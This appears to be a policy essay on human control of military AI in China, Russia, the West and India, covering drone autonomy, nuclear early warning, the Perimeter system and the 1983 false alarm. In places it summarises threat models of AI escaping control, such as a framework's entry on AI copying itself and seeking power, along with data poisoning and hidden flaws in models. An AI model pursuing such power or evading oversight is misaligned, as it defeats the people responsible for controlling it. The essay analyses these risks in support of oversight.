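In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, objected to giving algorithms power over life and death and warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway". He added that the future shown in the film *The Terminator* could one day come true. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI suppliers and its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

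The ministry's English text makes a broader commitment than its Chinese one. Both versions, which Tencent News printed together, require people to stay in charge of military AI, but only the English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) carried that clause to foreign readers. The difference may be only a loose translation, but a Chinese officer who read the statement in Chinese would not have seen the requirement. Jiang also objected to AI that affects decisions about war "excessively", which leaves room for a good deal of influence.

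Morris and colleagues call the criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing AI for war. This does not quite prove hypocrisy, since an army can want military AI and still favour limits on it. The charge is more convincing against Chinese officers who praise units that choose their own targets, because those units would give algorithms the power that Jiang condemned.

Xi Jinping's statement carries more weight but is less about the military. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted governments to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not mention weapons or armed forces, but the PLA's website posted a video the same day headlined with his line about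 human control.

In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, Rebecca Arcesati calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She thinks he probably meant systems that run amok, but finds it unclear whether he shares researchers' worries about alignment. Chinese officials have long asked for "controllable" AI, which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, depending on the context. An essay published in the party's leading theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested a still broader meaning that includes preserving human judgement.

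The most explicit official text on this risk is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. It is guidance for civilian developers and regulators and does not bind the PLA. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the framework's entry on loss of human control, which does not rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control. The framework asks developers to test regularly for signs of this danger and calls for stricter controls on AI that could help somebody build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

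Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who wrote the glossary entry, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI and proposed one. Under his definition, a system is out of control if it fails to pursue the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. He also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises or plans the group's military actions as well as paying or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. By these tests, a commander who sets the limits for a drone swarm may have overall control of it without effective control of any single strike. Jiang demands human control but does not specify which of the two he wants.

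### The same fear in Western defence writing

Directive 3000.09, NATO's principles and Trump's June 2026 memorandum do not describe an AI that works against its supervisors. The American defence act for 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI, but that is still far from a rule about how to control AGI.

Professional military writers go further, and their essays are the fairest comparison with Rong and Hu's article. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) argues that existing military frameworks cannot contain AGI and that its arrival will immediately disrupt strategic thought. Annett and Giordano (2026), at the US National Defense University, ask in *Losing the Loop* what role people will keep as systems become more autonomous.

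*Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) answers the dilemma that Rong and Hu left open. It predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any military that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. If so, an army that heeds Rong and Hu's warning will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. But the prediction assumes that the machines will keep fighting for the side that released them, which Rong and Hu doubted.

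## Russian military journals on autonomy and command

*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that Russian military experts who write about AI in combat mostly mean narrow systems built for particular tasks. They seldom discuss the AGI that worried Rong and Hu. They mainly debate how much of a commander's work narrow systems can take over.

Much of the Russian military debate on autonomy and command takes place in *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), the defence ministry's journal of military theory. In *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, Fink (2021) calls it the flagship journal of the General Staff, which directs the armed forces. Serving generals publish there, so it is a good guide to which ideas senior officers take seriously. However, the articles are signed opinion pieces and are not binding.

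### Automation and intellect

Luzin writes in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* that Soviet engineers began building automated command systems in the 1950s, alongside the missile programme. Such a system collects reports, displays them and passes on orders using rules that its engineers wrote in advance, and it does not learn. Russian authors call this *avtomatizatsiya*, or automation, and distinguish it from *intellektualizatsiya*, which means giving a system something like intellect. An intellectual system can make decisions with incomplete and conflicting information, and can change its own program in situations nobody planned for.

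An automated air-defence post, for example, might raise the alarm whenever an object crosses a set line above a set speed. An intellectual one might detect that the enemy has started flying more slowly and lower the speed threshold by itself.

The distinction helps readers see through publicity, since makers of fairly simple equipment like to call it AI. But it doesn't clearly cover much of today's software. Engineers usually train an image-recognition model before delivery and then leave it unchanged. Nobody wrote its rules by hand, so it isn't automation in the old sense, but it doesn't rewrite itself in battle either. Anyone who looks for danger mainly in systems that change themselves may therefore assume that a fixed model is safe. The model that learned to recognise netting instead of missile launchers was fixed, but it still failed because the enemy changed.

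### Three articles from *Voennaya Mysl*

V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, wrote the most cautious of the three in April 2021. According to Fink's review, he thinks commanding troops is much harder to automate than operating a weapon, because situations in war do not repeat themselves and nobody can write algorithms for all of them. For now, automation only prepares information, and the commander decides. Burenok lists five unsolved problems, including modelling how people reason in combat, understanding informal orders given in mortal danger, and enabling systems to keep learning while they work.

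Burenok ends by warning against the ability he uses to define AI, which is planning its own behaviour and changing its own algorithms. He writes that a designer who gives any system this ability is, in Fink's translation, "taking a very risky path", and takes the rest of humanity along. His remedy is "responsibility in creation", which is too general to guide an engineer. He could reconcile his hopes with his warning by letting a system learn only between missions and testing each new version before it returns to service, but Fink's review mentions no such rule.

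Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two co-authors were more enthusiastic in the summer of 2022. Their article appears in *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), published by CNA, an American research organisation. They worry about slow and mistaken command, because more effective weapons and a faster-changing battlefield make a commander's errors more damaging and sometimes leave no time to correct them. They expect AI to make command faster and more accurate, and call this "the reality of tomorrow". They don't say who would make the final decision, or consider that AI might also make such errors.

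When explaining how to defeat a technologically advanced state, they note that a more complex command system has more vulnerable parts, and that an attacker can win by destroying or suppressing those parts. This counts against the remedy, because a Russian command system built around AI would also be complex.

Sergeantov and colleagues also predict that the main rule of future war will be "nothing is forbidden". Two issues later the journal published E. A. Glukhov, a colonel of justice who favours many prohibitions. He points out that neither Russian nor international law requires a person to take part when a robot kills. Russia had no special rules for military AI, and without a rule there is no offence to punish. Blame is even harder to assign when a system learns, because the developer cannot answer for a program that has since changed itself, and the user cannot fully control a machine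 whose rules of behaviour he does not know.

Glukhov accepts that AI may prepare decisions for a person to approve. But the person must not become "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon", who presses whatever button the machine recommends. He wants the law to do several things:

- list the decisions that only a person may make, and the weapons that AI may never control;
- state when a system may act alone, for example against a missile approaching a command post;
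- make a system stop when it sees a white flag, raised hands or a wounded soldier;
- divide liability among the state, the command and the manufacturer, including for technical faults that no operator caused;
- protect an operator who rejects the machine's advice.

The last proposal would relieve some of the pressure on officers like the colonel with 240 strikes to approve, who may follow the machine because that is easier to defend than overruling it. But Glukhov's wording is weaker than it first appears, because the law would set out when an operator may disagree without penalty, which suggests that he otherwise disagrees at his own risk. A law that protected him unless he acted unreasonably would be safer.

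His evidence that machines already kill on their own is weaker than his legal argument. One of his two cases is the machine gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, but a human operator reportedly fired it remotely.

### In the loop now, watching later

Russian officials regularly promise that people will keep making the decisions. Bendett found one public defence ministry document on the subject, from March 2023, and it reserves many aspects of military AI for human control. In a February 2026 newspaper interview, Colonel General Vasily Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff, called AI "primarily an operator's assistant, not a decision maker", according to TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army*. He also said that people without technical support can no longer keep up the necessary pace. If so, the person who makes the final decision is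 the slowest part of the system, and an army that needs to act faster has a reason to remove that person.

Many Russian writers expect military systems to become more autonomous. Bendett describes a future in which people mainly monitor the battlefield, analyse the decisions of robotic systems and supervise the issuing of attack commands. Glukhov cites press reports that Russia will move to fully autonomous groups of drones by 2035. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) surveys Russian military journals from 2014 to 2024 and cites writers who thought autonomous combat robots were 10 to 15 years away.

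Other researchers in Bendett's survey argue that the change should never reach command, because a commander draws on a lifetime of experience that does not fit into any computer program "in principle". A neural network trained on manuals and expert opinion will stay within what its examples contain, and miss the risky or inventive solution that a person might find under stress. Someone who believes this can still hand over routine target recognition to a machine, but not the conduct of a battle. The promise and the forecast come mostly from different people, so they are not necessarily parts of one plan.

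The move from approving strikes to monitoring them changes what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose one officer supervises 12 drones, and each proposes a target every four minutes, for a total of 180 proposals an hour. If he needs 30 seconds to check each one, he can check 120 an hour. The other 60 strikes don't happen if the drones need his approval, but they go ahead unchecked if he can only object.

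Whether he has lost control depends on those 60 strikes. If his commander has confined the drones to a stretch of front where only enemy vehicles move, both men can still foresee roughly what they will hit, and may reasonably accept the risk. They could not foresee this in a town. The transition is a deliberate surrender of some control, and becomes a loss of control only when the supervisor can no longer see, judge or stop the attacks for which he is formally responsible.

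Luzin describes habits in the Russian army that would make this more likely. Officers may follow a system's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility, or ignore them altogether because they think the system's designers know nothing about real war. Decisions also tend to move up the chain of command. In the autumn of 2020, for instance, the national command centre in Moscow directly managed a peacekeeping unit's journey from its base to an airfield. A headquarters that supervises in such detail will quickly be overloaded if it also has to monitor machines.

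### What the army has built

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the software itself. It draws on official journals and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups used by engineers and volunteers who support the war. The official plan treats AI as support. An "intelligent" component would forecast how far and how fast an attack will advance and what losses to expect, then propose courses of action for the commander to choose from.

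Russian assessments of the technology do not support this plan well. Engineers rate readiness on a scale from 1, for basic principles only, to 9, for a system proven in use. The Russian military rates its image, sound and signal processing at 6 to 9, but its language processing at 1 to 3. Engineers have plenty of drone video, and combat soon shows whether a recognition program works. Military documents are harder to process because a program must interpret context and intent. The armed forces had no certified language software in use.

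The mature technology therefore finds targets and guides weapons, tasks that leave a person the least time to judge. The AI adviser for commanders that is promised in official texts depends partly on technology that is still immature. Commanders spend more than 55% of their time in planning and running operations on preparing, presenting and approving documents, so they could use the help. CSIS expects civilian engineers to narrow the gap by adapting commercial language models, which have improved so fast that the low rating may soon be out of date.

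The army has also become less ambitious about its networks. For two decades it tried to build a single automated system that would link headquarters, sensors and weapons. An earlier attempt at the tactical level had unreliable data links and was vulnerable to jamming. The army has since shifted its effort to smaller programs for drones. According to a senior officer in Russia's drone forces, drones carry out up to 80% of fire missions. One of these programs, Glaz/Groza, turns a drone operator's click on a video image into coordinates and firing data for artillery. It has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. People still choose the target and fire the gun, but they have less time to reconsider.

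In 2025 the defence ministry began to gather drone video, strike results and pilots' performance in a central database, partly to train AI. Each recording carries the pilot's personal number, which is supposed to make false reports impossible. That is a sensible defence against the invented readiness figures that trouble the PLA, but the number only identifies who flew the drone, so a strike on a decoy could still be recorded as a hit on a real tank.

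### Drones that lose their operators

Jamming at the front has led to more autonomy than most of the journal articles predicted. An operator normally steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, and can no longer aim if the enemy jams that link. Designers can reduce this weakness by having the drone do some of the operator's work.

| Guidance | What a person chooses | What happens when jamming cuts the link |
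|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The target and the flight path | The attack usually fails |
| Locking on | The target | The drone carries on to that target, and nobody can call it off |
| Autonomous search | An area and a kind of target | The drone goes on searching and attacks what it recognises |

Only the last kind is an autonomous weapon in the American sense. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) points out that a system can be autonomous in one function without being autonomous as a whole. For example, a drone that locks on to a target steers itself but doesn't choose the target.

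Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The evidence for Russian weapons that choose their own targets is more recent. In July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, struck a Ukrainian facility. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the wreck had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software in another wreck. In November the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN wrote that Russia already used drones and missiles that lock on to a target and continue toward it after losing contact with their operators. They cited Ukrainian intelligence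 as their source on weapons that search for and choose targets by themselves.

All this evidence comes from one side of the war, though wreckage is better evidence than a statement. The missing antenna suggests that nobody steered the Molniya at the end. It does not show that the drone picked its target, because the crew could have entered coordinates before launch and the drone could have used its camera only to navigate. American Tomahawk missiles did this in the 1980s by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Readable recognition code is more informative because it shows what kinds of object the drone was programmed to find, but it does not show how small an area the crew had set.

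If the reports are right, a crude version of the technology arrived sooner than the 10 to 15 years the journals forecast. That forecast, made in 2021 and 2023, was for adaptable combat robots. A disposable aircraft that flies into anything resembling a lorry requires much less sophisticated technology. Burenok was right that weapons would be easier to automate than command.

Jamming also undermines the role of human monitor that Russian writers have planned for the future. An operator who can object only over a radio link can't do so once the link fails, so the enemy can remove him from the loop without either army having decided to. Glukhov's white flag helps only if engineers have taught the drone to recognise one. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will completely displace human targeting.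 The evidence doesn't support this for long-range artillery or the choice of major targets, where operators usually have more time or a working connection, but it is a fair description of the pressure on small drones under heavy jamming.

### Reliability, interference and foreign software

Russian specialists writing in 2025 are more worried about the technology itself than Sergeantov was. Zatsarinny and Ivanov published *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* (2025) in the journal of the academy that Burenok heads. They begin with the difficulty of explaining a neural network's output, which they think requires a complete revision of military standards and certification. They then discuss attacks on training data and on the models themselves. As remedies, they propose carefully selected data, reference models and test sites that imitate real conditions.

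They also say that most Russian AI development still depends on foreign platforms, including operating systems, programming tools and hardware. Sanctions limit access to these, and the lack of Russian components makes it hard to build anything the army can trust. They propose a complete domestic platform. The armed forces have had part of one since 2013, when they adopted the Russian operating system Astra Linux for automated command. But CSIS found developers adapting foreign AI models for military use, including France's Mistral, China's Qwen and America's LLaMA.

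These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on a closed network. A supplier then can't switch off or alter a military system from outside, which is the danger the White House raised in its June 2026 memorandum. Running them this way doesn't show a Russian engineer what was in the training data, or whether somebody planted a hidden flaw there.

Ordinary applications have already caused more visible harm. Russian troops used AlpineQuest, a navigation program for hikers, to mark targets and plan routes. In early 2025 a doctored copy circulated that secretly sent out its users' locations, contacts and files. Units also coordinated attacks over Discord, an American chat service for gamers, until the Russian authorities banned it in 2024, which disrupted the improvised networks.

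In *Methodology for Assessing Risks of Artificial Intelligence Technologies Application* (2025), A. E. Nikolaev and I. A. Abramov of Russia's Military University of Radioelectronics try to quantify the risks of AI that processes information for military headquarters. They divide a system into hardware, software, information and staff, and list enemy action as a risk to all four. In their method, testers run the system in realistic conditions, count how often each threat makes it fail, and combine the results. If the system needs every part to work, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, so four parts that each work 95% of the time give a system that works about 81% of the time.

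The method has a serious mistake at an earlier step. Nikolaev and Abramov assume that any one threat is enough to cause a failure, but then multiply the probabilities of the threats, which gives the chance that all of them occur together. A headquarters that used the published formula would therefore calculate a lower risk each time it found another threat. For example, if false input data causes failure in 10% of trials and tampering with the model independently causes failure in 20%, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%, but the formula gives 2%. If testers find a third independent threat that causes failure in 10% of trials, the true figure rises to about 35%, while the formula's falls to 0.2%.

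The slip is easy to correct, but the assumption of independence is harder to fix because a capable enemy would attack the data, the software and the staff at the same time. Independence also matters for human control. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and an officer independently misses one in ten of its errors, errors get through in only 1% of cases. If the officer accepts whatever the machine produces, they get through in 10% of cases.

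### American testing rules

These proposals resemble the realistic trials that US Directive 3000.09 already requires for weapons. Nikolaev and Abramov go further in one way by applying such tests to headquarters software, much of which the directive may not cover. A Russian unit using a downloaded foreign model could hardly meet the directive's requirement for auditable data, and an American unit using a commercial model might struggle as well.

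The larger difference is that the Pentagon's rules are binding, while Zatsarinny, Ivanov, Nikolaev and Abramov can only make recommendations. Russia does have state military standards for automated command systems, but CSIS finds that they neglect cybersecurity and data management.

Russia has often tested its systems in combat instead. In 2018 it sent the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle, to Syria, where it repeatedly lost communications and could not fire effectively while moving. Chatham House, the London research institute, wrote in 2021 that the Russian military moves to operational trials faster than the American military, and attributed this to a greater tolerance of accidents or possibly less regard for the laws of war. Combat exposes faults that testers would miss on a range, and no one has to imitate the enemy, but it puts nearby soldiers and civilians at risk from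 a system that may not work.

Combat testing also depends on somebody seeing the result. The ministry's new database is updated with video sent back by piloted drones. A drone that has a camera and a computer but no radio sends nothing back, so if it mistakes a bus for an army lorry, its makers may never find out.

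## Russian officers on AI in nuclear warning and launch

Russian military writers disagree about how much command of conventional forces machines can take over, but they largely agree that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. That control is hard to verify. Software already handles much of nuclear warning, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were killed.

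### From sensor to leader

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure, mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same in Russia. It has five steps:

1. Satellites or radars detect what may be a missile. A computer processes the signal and raises an alarm with a threat level, such as "a single target" or "a massive launch".
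2. The duty crew examines the evidence and sends its own assessment to the headquarters of the early-warning army. From there it goes to the air-defence command and then to the General Staff.
3. An officer at the General Staff's command centre validates the alarm and calls the country's leaders over a secure network. The call probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
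4. If they agree, they use portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send a *preliminary command*. This launches nothing. In peacetime the system physically cannot carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command makes it able to.
5. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on its own territory. The leaders can then order a launch or decide against it.

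Software acts alone mainly at the start of the warning and launch process, when the computer raises the alarm. Some alarms appear to go to the General Staff without anyone reviewing them first.

The last step is the strongest safeguard, because a faulty program would have to report a false explosion as well as a false missile. But Russia's published doctrine now allows its leaders to skip this step. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and the 2024 version adds massive launches of other air and space weapons. Firing on such data alone is called launch on warning. Podvig cautions that the wording may only be meant to keep an attacker guessing. If Russia did rely on launch on warning, its leaders would have minutes to decide, and their decision would depend entirely on the warning system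 and the people who check it.

### What officers and scholars say

The widest survey of Russian views is *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), an annotated bibliography from the London-based European Leadership Network. It draws mainly on military journals for warning and command, and on international relations journals for arms control. The two kinds of journal only occasionally share authors.

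The study quotes Colonel Sergei Suchkov on a real missile launch in March 2022. Russian radars and command posts detected the missile, he said, but staff made the final judgement on whether the launch was valid after analysing the missile's flight. Army Recognition's *Russia missile attack early warning system to get new-generation radars by 2030* (2022) identifies Suchkov as head of the missile-warning centre. The missile was apparently North Korean. If so, this was an easy case, because nobody in Moscow had reason to expect an attack from North Korea.

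Unofficial notes on the study, posted on the website Knowt, summarise several other statements, but the notes' wording is less reliable than the study's. Yury Anoshko, who heads the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, would let AI do calculations and diagnose faults in radar stations. He wants people to make every decision based on warning data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences". Like China's defence ministry spokesman, he cites *The Terminator* as a warning. Igor Fazletdinov, a military scholar, goes further, arguing that AI, however advanced, should not remove people from the control of nuclear forces.

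Anoshko's argument weakens if software comes to make fewer mistakes than the staff do. Fazletdinov's would still hold if it is based on responsibility, like the case for human command in the *PLA Daily*.

Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, who commands the Strategic Missile Forces, describes the system that delivers launch orders as automated but not automatic, meaning a person must act. He also rejects the idea that AI will replace human duty shifts. According to Knowt, the Don-2N radar in Moscow can track more than 100 ballistic targets by itself, but it also needs an operator to press the button to fire an interceptor. Machines are given more autonomy in guarding the missiles. Some launch sites have a remote-controlled gun system that can also operate on its own, and researchers are still working on how such systems should tell friend from foe.

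A person who launches the missiles may still depend on a machine for all his information about an attack. Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people can no longer process the volume of modern radar imagery and that neural networks should do it. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, warns in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council that officers may stay in every stage of the process but form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. This worries him more than machines that launch missiles. Gallyamov likewise argues that a nominal human in the loop does not guarantee real control, and recommends that a group make nuclear decisions. A group would help little, however, if its members had all heard the same report.

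### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But they could not see any missiles in the satellite picture, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. Investigators reportedly found later that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

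Petrov also doubted the warning because a surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and he did not expect the United States to begin a war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier and was known to raise false alarms. Chatham House emphasizes his gut feeling more, but his experience with an unreliable system had also shaped that feeling.

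Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff before Petrov's assessment did. The General Staff received alarms fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anybody was preparing to act on this one. The most serious step the leaders could have taken at that point was to issue the preliminary command.

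Petrov's check was still useful because he used evidence that the program did not. The system had passed its technical inspection, and a second computer running the same software would have repeated the error. But his background knowledge helped only because an attack was unlikely and the system was poor. The invented figures below show how much its value depends on those two conditions, assuming that a real attack always triggers an alarm.

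| Situation | Chance of an attack that night | Chance of a false alarm that night | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night, unreliable system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary night, much better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Severe crisis, unreliable system | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

An officer who dismisses every alarm is almost always right in the first situation and usually wrong in the third. He can judge an alarm somewhat better by the number of missiles it shows. If false alarms always show only a few missiles, and only one real attack in 20 would start that way, then an alarm showing a few missiles in the third situation has about a 34% chance of being real, down from 91% but still far too high to ignore.

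The second row matters most for AI. A better system raises far fewer false alarms, which is a large gain, but each one is more convincing. Officers in 1983 doubted the computer because they had reason to. Their successors may have seen a machine give correct answers for years before it makes its first serious mistake.

A check like Petrov's could also fail if the software falsely reported a massive launch instead of a small one, because he expected a real attack to involve many missiles. It could fail if one AI model produced both the alarm and the picture the officer used to test it. Under launch on warning, the officer might not have time to check the alarm.

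People also cause false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar unit, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a report of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a fault sent an automatic alert order to about 30 command centres of the missile forces. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. This is good evidence for human scepticism, but a general who needs his orders obeyed might see it as a reason to rely less on people.

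American officers also had some freedom to act on doubtful data. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) says that the duty controller at Strategic Air Command could, apparently on his own authority, send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. An opponent who sees this precaution may take it for preparation to attack, even though it launches nothing.

### Perimeter

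Perimeter was one way to get orders to surviving Soviet missiles if a strike killed the leaders or destroyed the General Staff. Its best-established part is a set of command missiles that can send a launch order to individual silos, bypassing the headquarters in between. The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch, but only after the post confirms that nuclear explosions have taken place and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.

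It is unknown how much freedom the people at that post have. Popular accounts call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that decides alone. A commentator named Khrolenko, quoted by the 311 Institute, claims that AI software would itself decide to retaliate if the General Staff and the leaders' command system stopped responding.

Soviet documents contradict the stronger versions of this story. According to Podvig, planners in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they could switch on in a period of threat, after warning the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. He concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. This is much better evidence than Khrolenko's assertion, but it concerns the Soviet system, which Russia could have changed since.

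Stefanovich also writes that a person always remains in Perimeter's chain, but he considers full automation technically feasible. He thinks that handing authority to machines in advance could return to the agenda if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly. Fox News reports that Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, reads Perimeter's survival as a sign that Russia prefers semiautomatic systems to fully automated ones. That is a weak inference, since a Cold War system may survive because nobody wants to take on the work of replacing it.

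Perimeter makes "human control" harder to define, even with people at the reserve post. The president gives his authorisation before he knows whether an attack has happened, and the crew may have to act later, when they cannot ask anyone for guidance. Their instruments indicate explosions, and silent communication lines suggest that the leaders are dead, but from a bunker they could hardly check either. If their orders are to launch whenever the listed conditions are met, they are formally in the loop but have little to decide for themselves.

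Perimeter may also protect human judgement earlier in the process, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. Sending the preliminary command on a false alarm would remove one barrier, but a launch from the reserve post would still require nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The system is therefore fairly safe against a single software error, but less safe in a war in which one nuclear weapon has already exploded and attacks have cut the lines to Moscow.

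### The Western pledges and Russia's answer

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, while the later Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. Britain had also promised that June to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

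According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), the Trump administration renewed the American pledge in May 2026, saying the United States will keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The pledge no longer refers to "all actions critical" to those decisions, so one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, even though the new wording sounds firmer. The change may only be a matter of drafting. A policy statement that Congress passed for 2025 is narrower, and calls for "positive human actions" only in carrying out the president's decisions.

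In spring 2026, Russia made a comparable statement in its national report to that year's NPT conference. According to the report, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes the passage and describes it as apparently the first Russian statement of the kind.

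Russia has therefore accepted the principle, though on its own and in less specific terms. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than the Western wording, but the sentence describes what Russia already does and does not identify which actions require a person. The Western pledges also have gaps. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to apply the principle.

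Russia has given some reasons for avoiding a common text. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That is a fair objection, though "decisive human involvement" is no clearer. In its 2026 report, Russia also treats measures to reduce nuclear risks as inseparable from the wider security situation, and sees little value in them at present.

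UN votes do not reliably show which states accept human control. In a December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Russia voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France, even though those three had already made their own pledge on human control. China did not vote against it. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, but it does not cover military uses, the newspaper Kommersant reported.

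In its statement, Russia promises strict control by the highest political and military leaders, which is also hard to reconcile with Perimeter, because Perimeter exists for the case in which those leaders are dead. Russia could reply that the leaders exercise their control beforehand, through the preliminary command. But the president would then have approved a launch that depends on later events he cannot assess. Russia could deal with this case more directly by promising that a person at the reserve post must always be free to refuse.

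## India's test for trustworthy military AI, and Pakistan's warnings about accidents

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and a missile can fly from one to the other in a few minutes. Yet when they discuss the dangers of military AI, Indian officials mostly ask whether a system is good enough to use, while Pakistani officials are more concerned with how little time anyone would have to correct a mistake.

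India's armed forces published little official thinking on AI until recently. Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), which coordinates the army, navy and air force, published an early text, the *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces*, in 2020. In *AI in the Indian Armed Services*, Bommakanti (2021) found that the services' doctrines took a limited view of AI or left it out, although all three services already used it in some form.

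### What ETAI covers

On 17 October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines for the Armed Forces. The Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory that specialises in codes and ciphers, developed the framework. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, Chauhan wanted systems that work as intended and withstand enemy attack. Kamat wanted to prevent mission failures and "unintended consequences".

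ETAI has five principles. The launch statement does not define them, but they have fairly settled meanings in AI engineering:

- *Reliability and robustness*: the system does its job consistently, including in conditions unlike those of its training.
- *Safety and security*: it does not cause unintended harm, and an enemy cannot easily corrupt it or take it over.
- *Transparency*: people can find out how its makers built it and why it gave a particular output.
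- *Fairness*: it does not make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others.
- *Privacy*: it protects personal information in its data.

The framework also contains criteria for judging a system, and the guidelines list measures that developers should take in the AI "pipeline", the sequence from collecting data to using the finished model. The launch statement mentions "a comprehensive set of criteria" but gives none of them, so the following example is invented. For a border camera, a criterion under reliability might be accuracy in fog, and the matching measure might be to train and test the camera on foggy images.

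Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, described ETAI as a risk-based assessment framework for defence. "Risk-based" usually means that testers examine a system more thoroughly if its failure could do more harm, so a missile-defence program would face harder tests than a translation tool. The launch statement doesn't explain how to rank systems or who decides. This omission matters for planning software, which might look harmless because it doesn't fire weapons, but could mislead a general about whether to attack.

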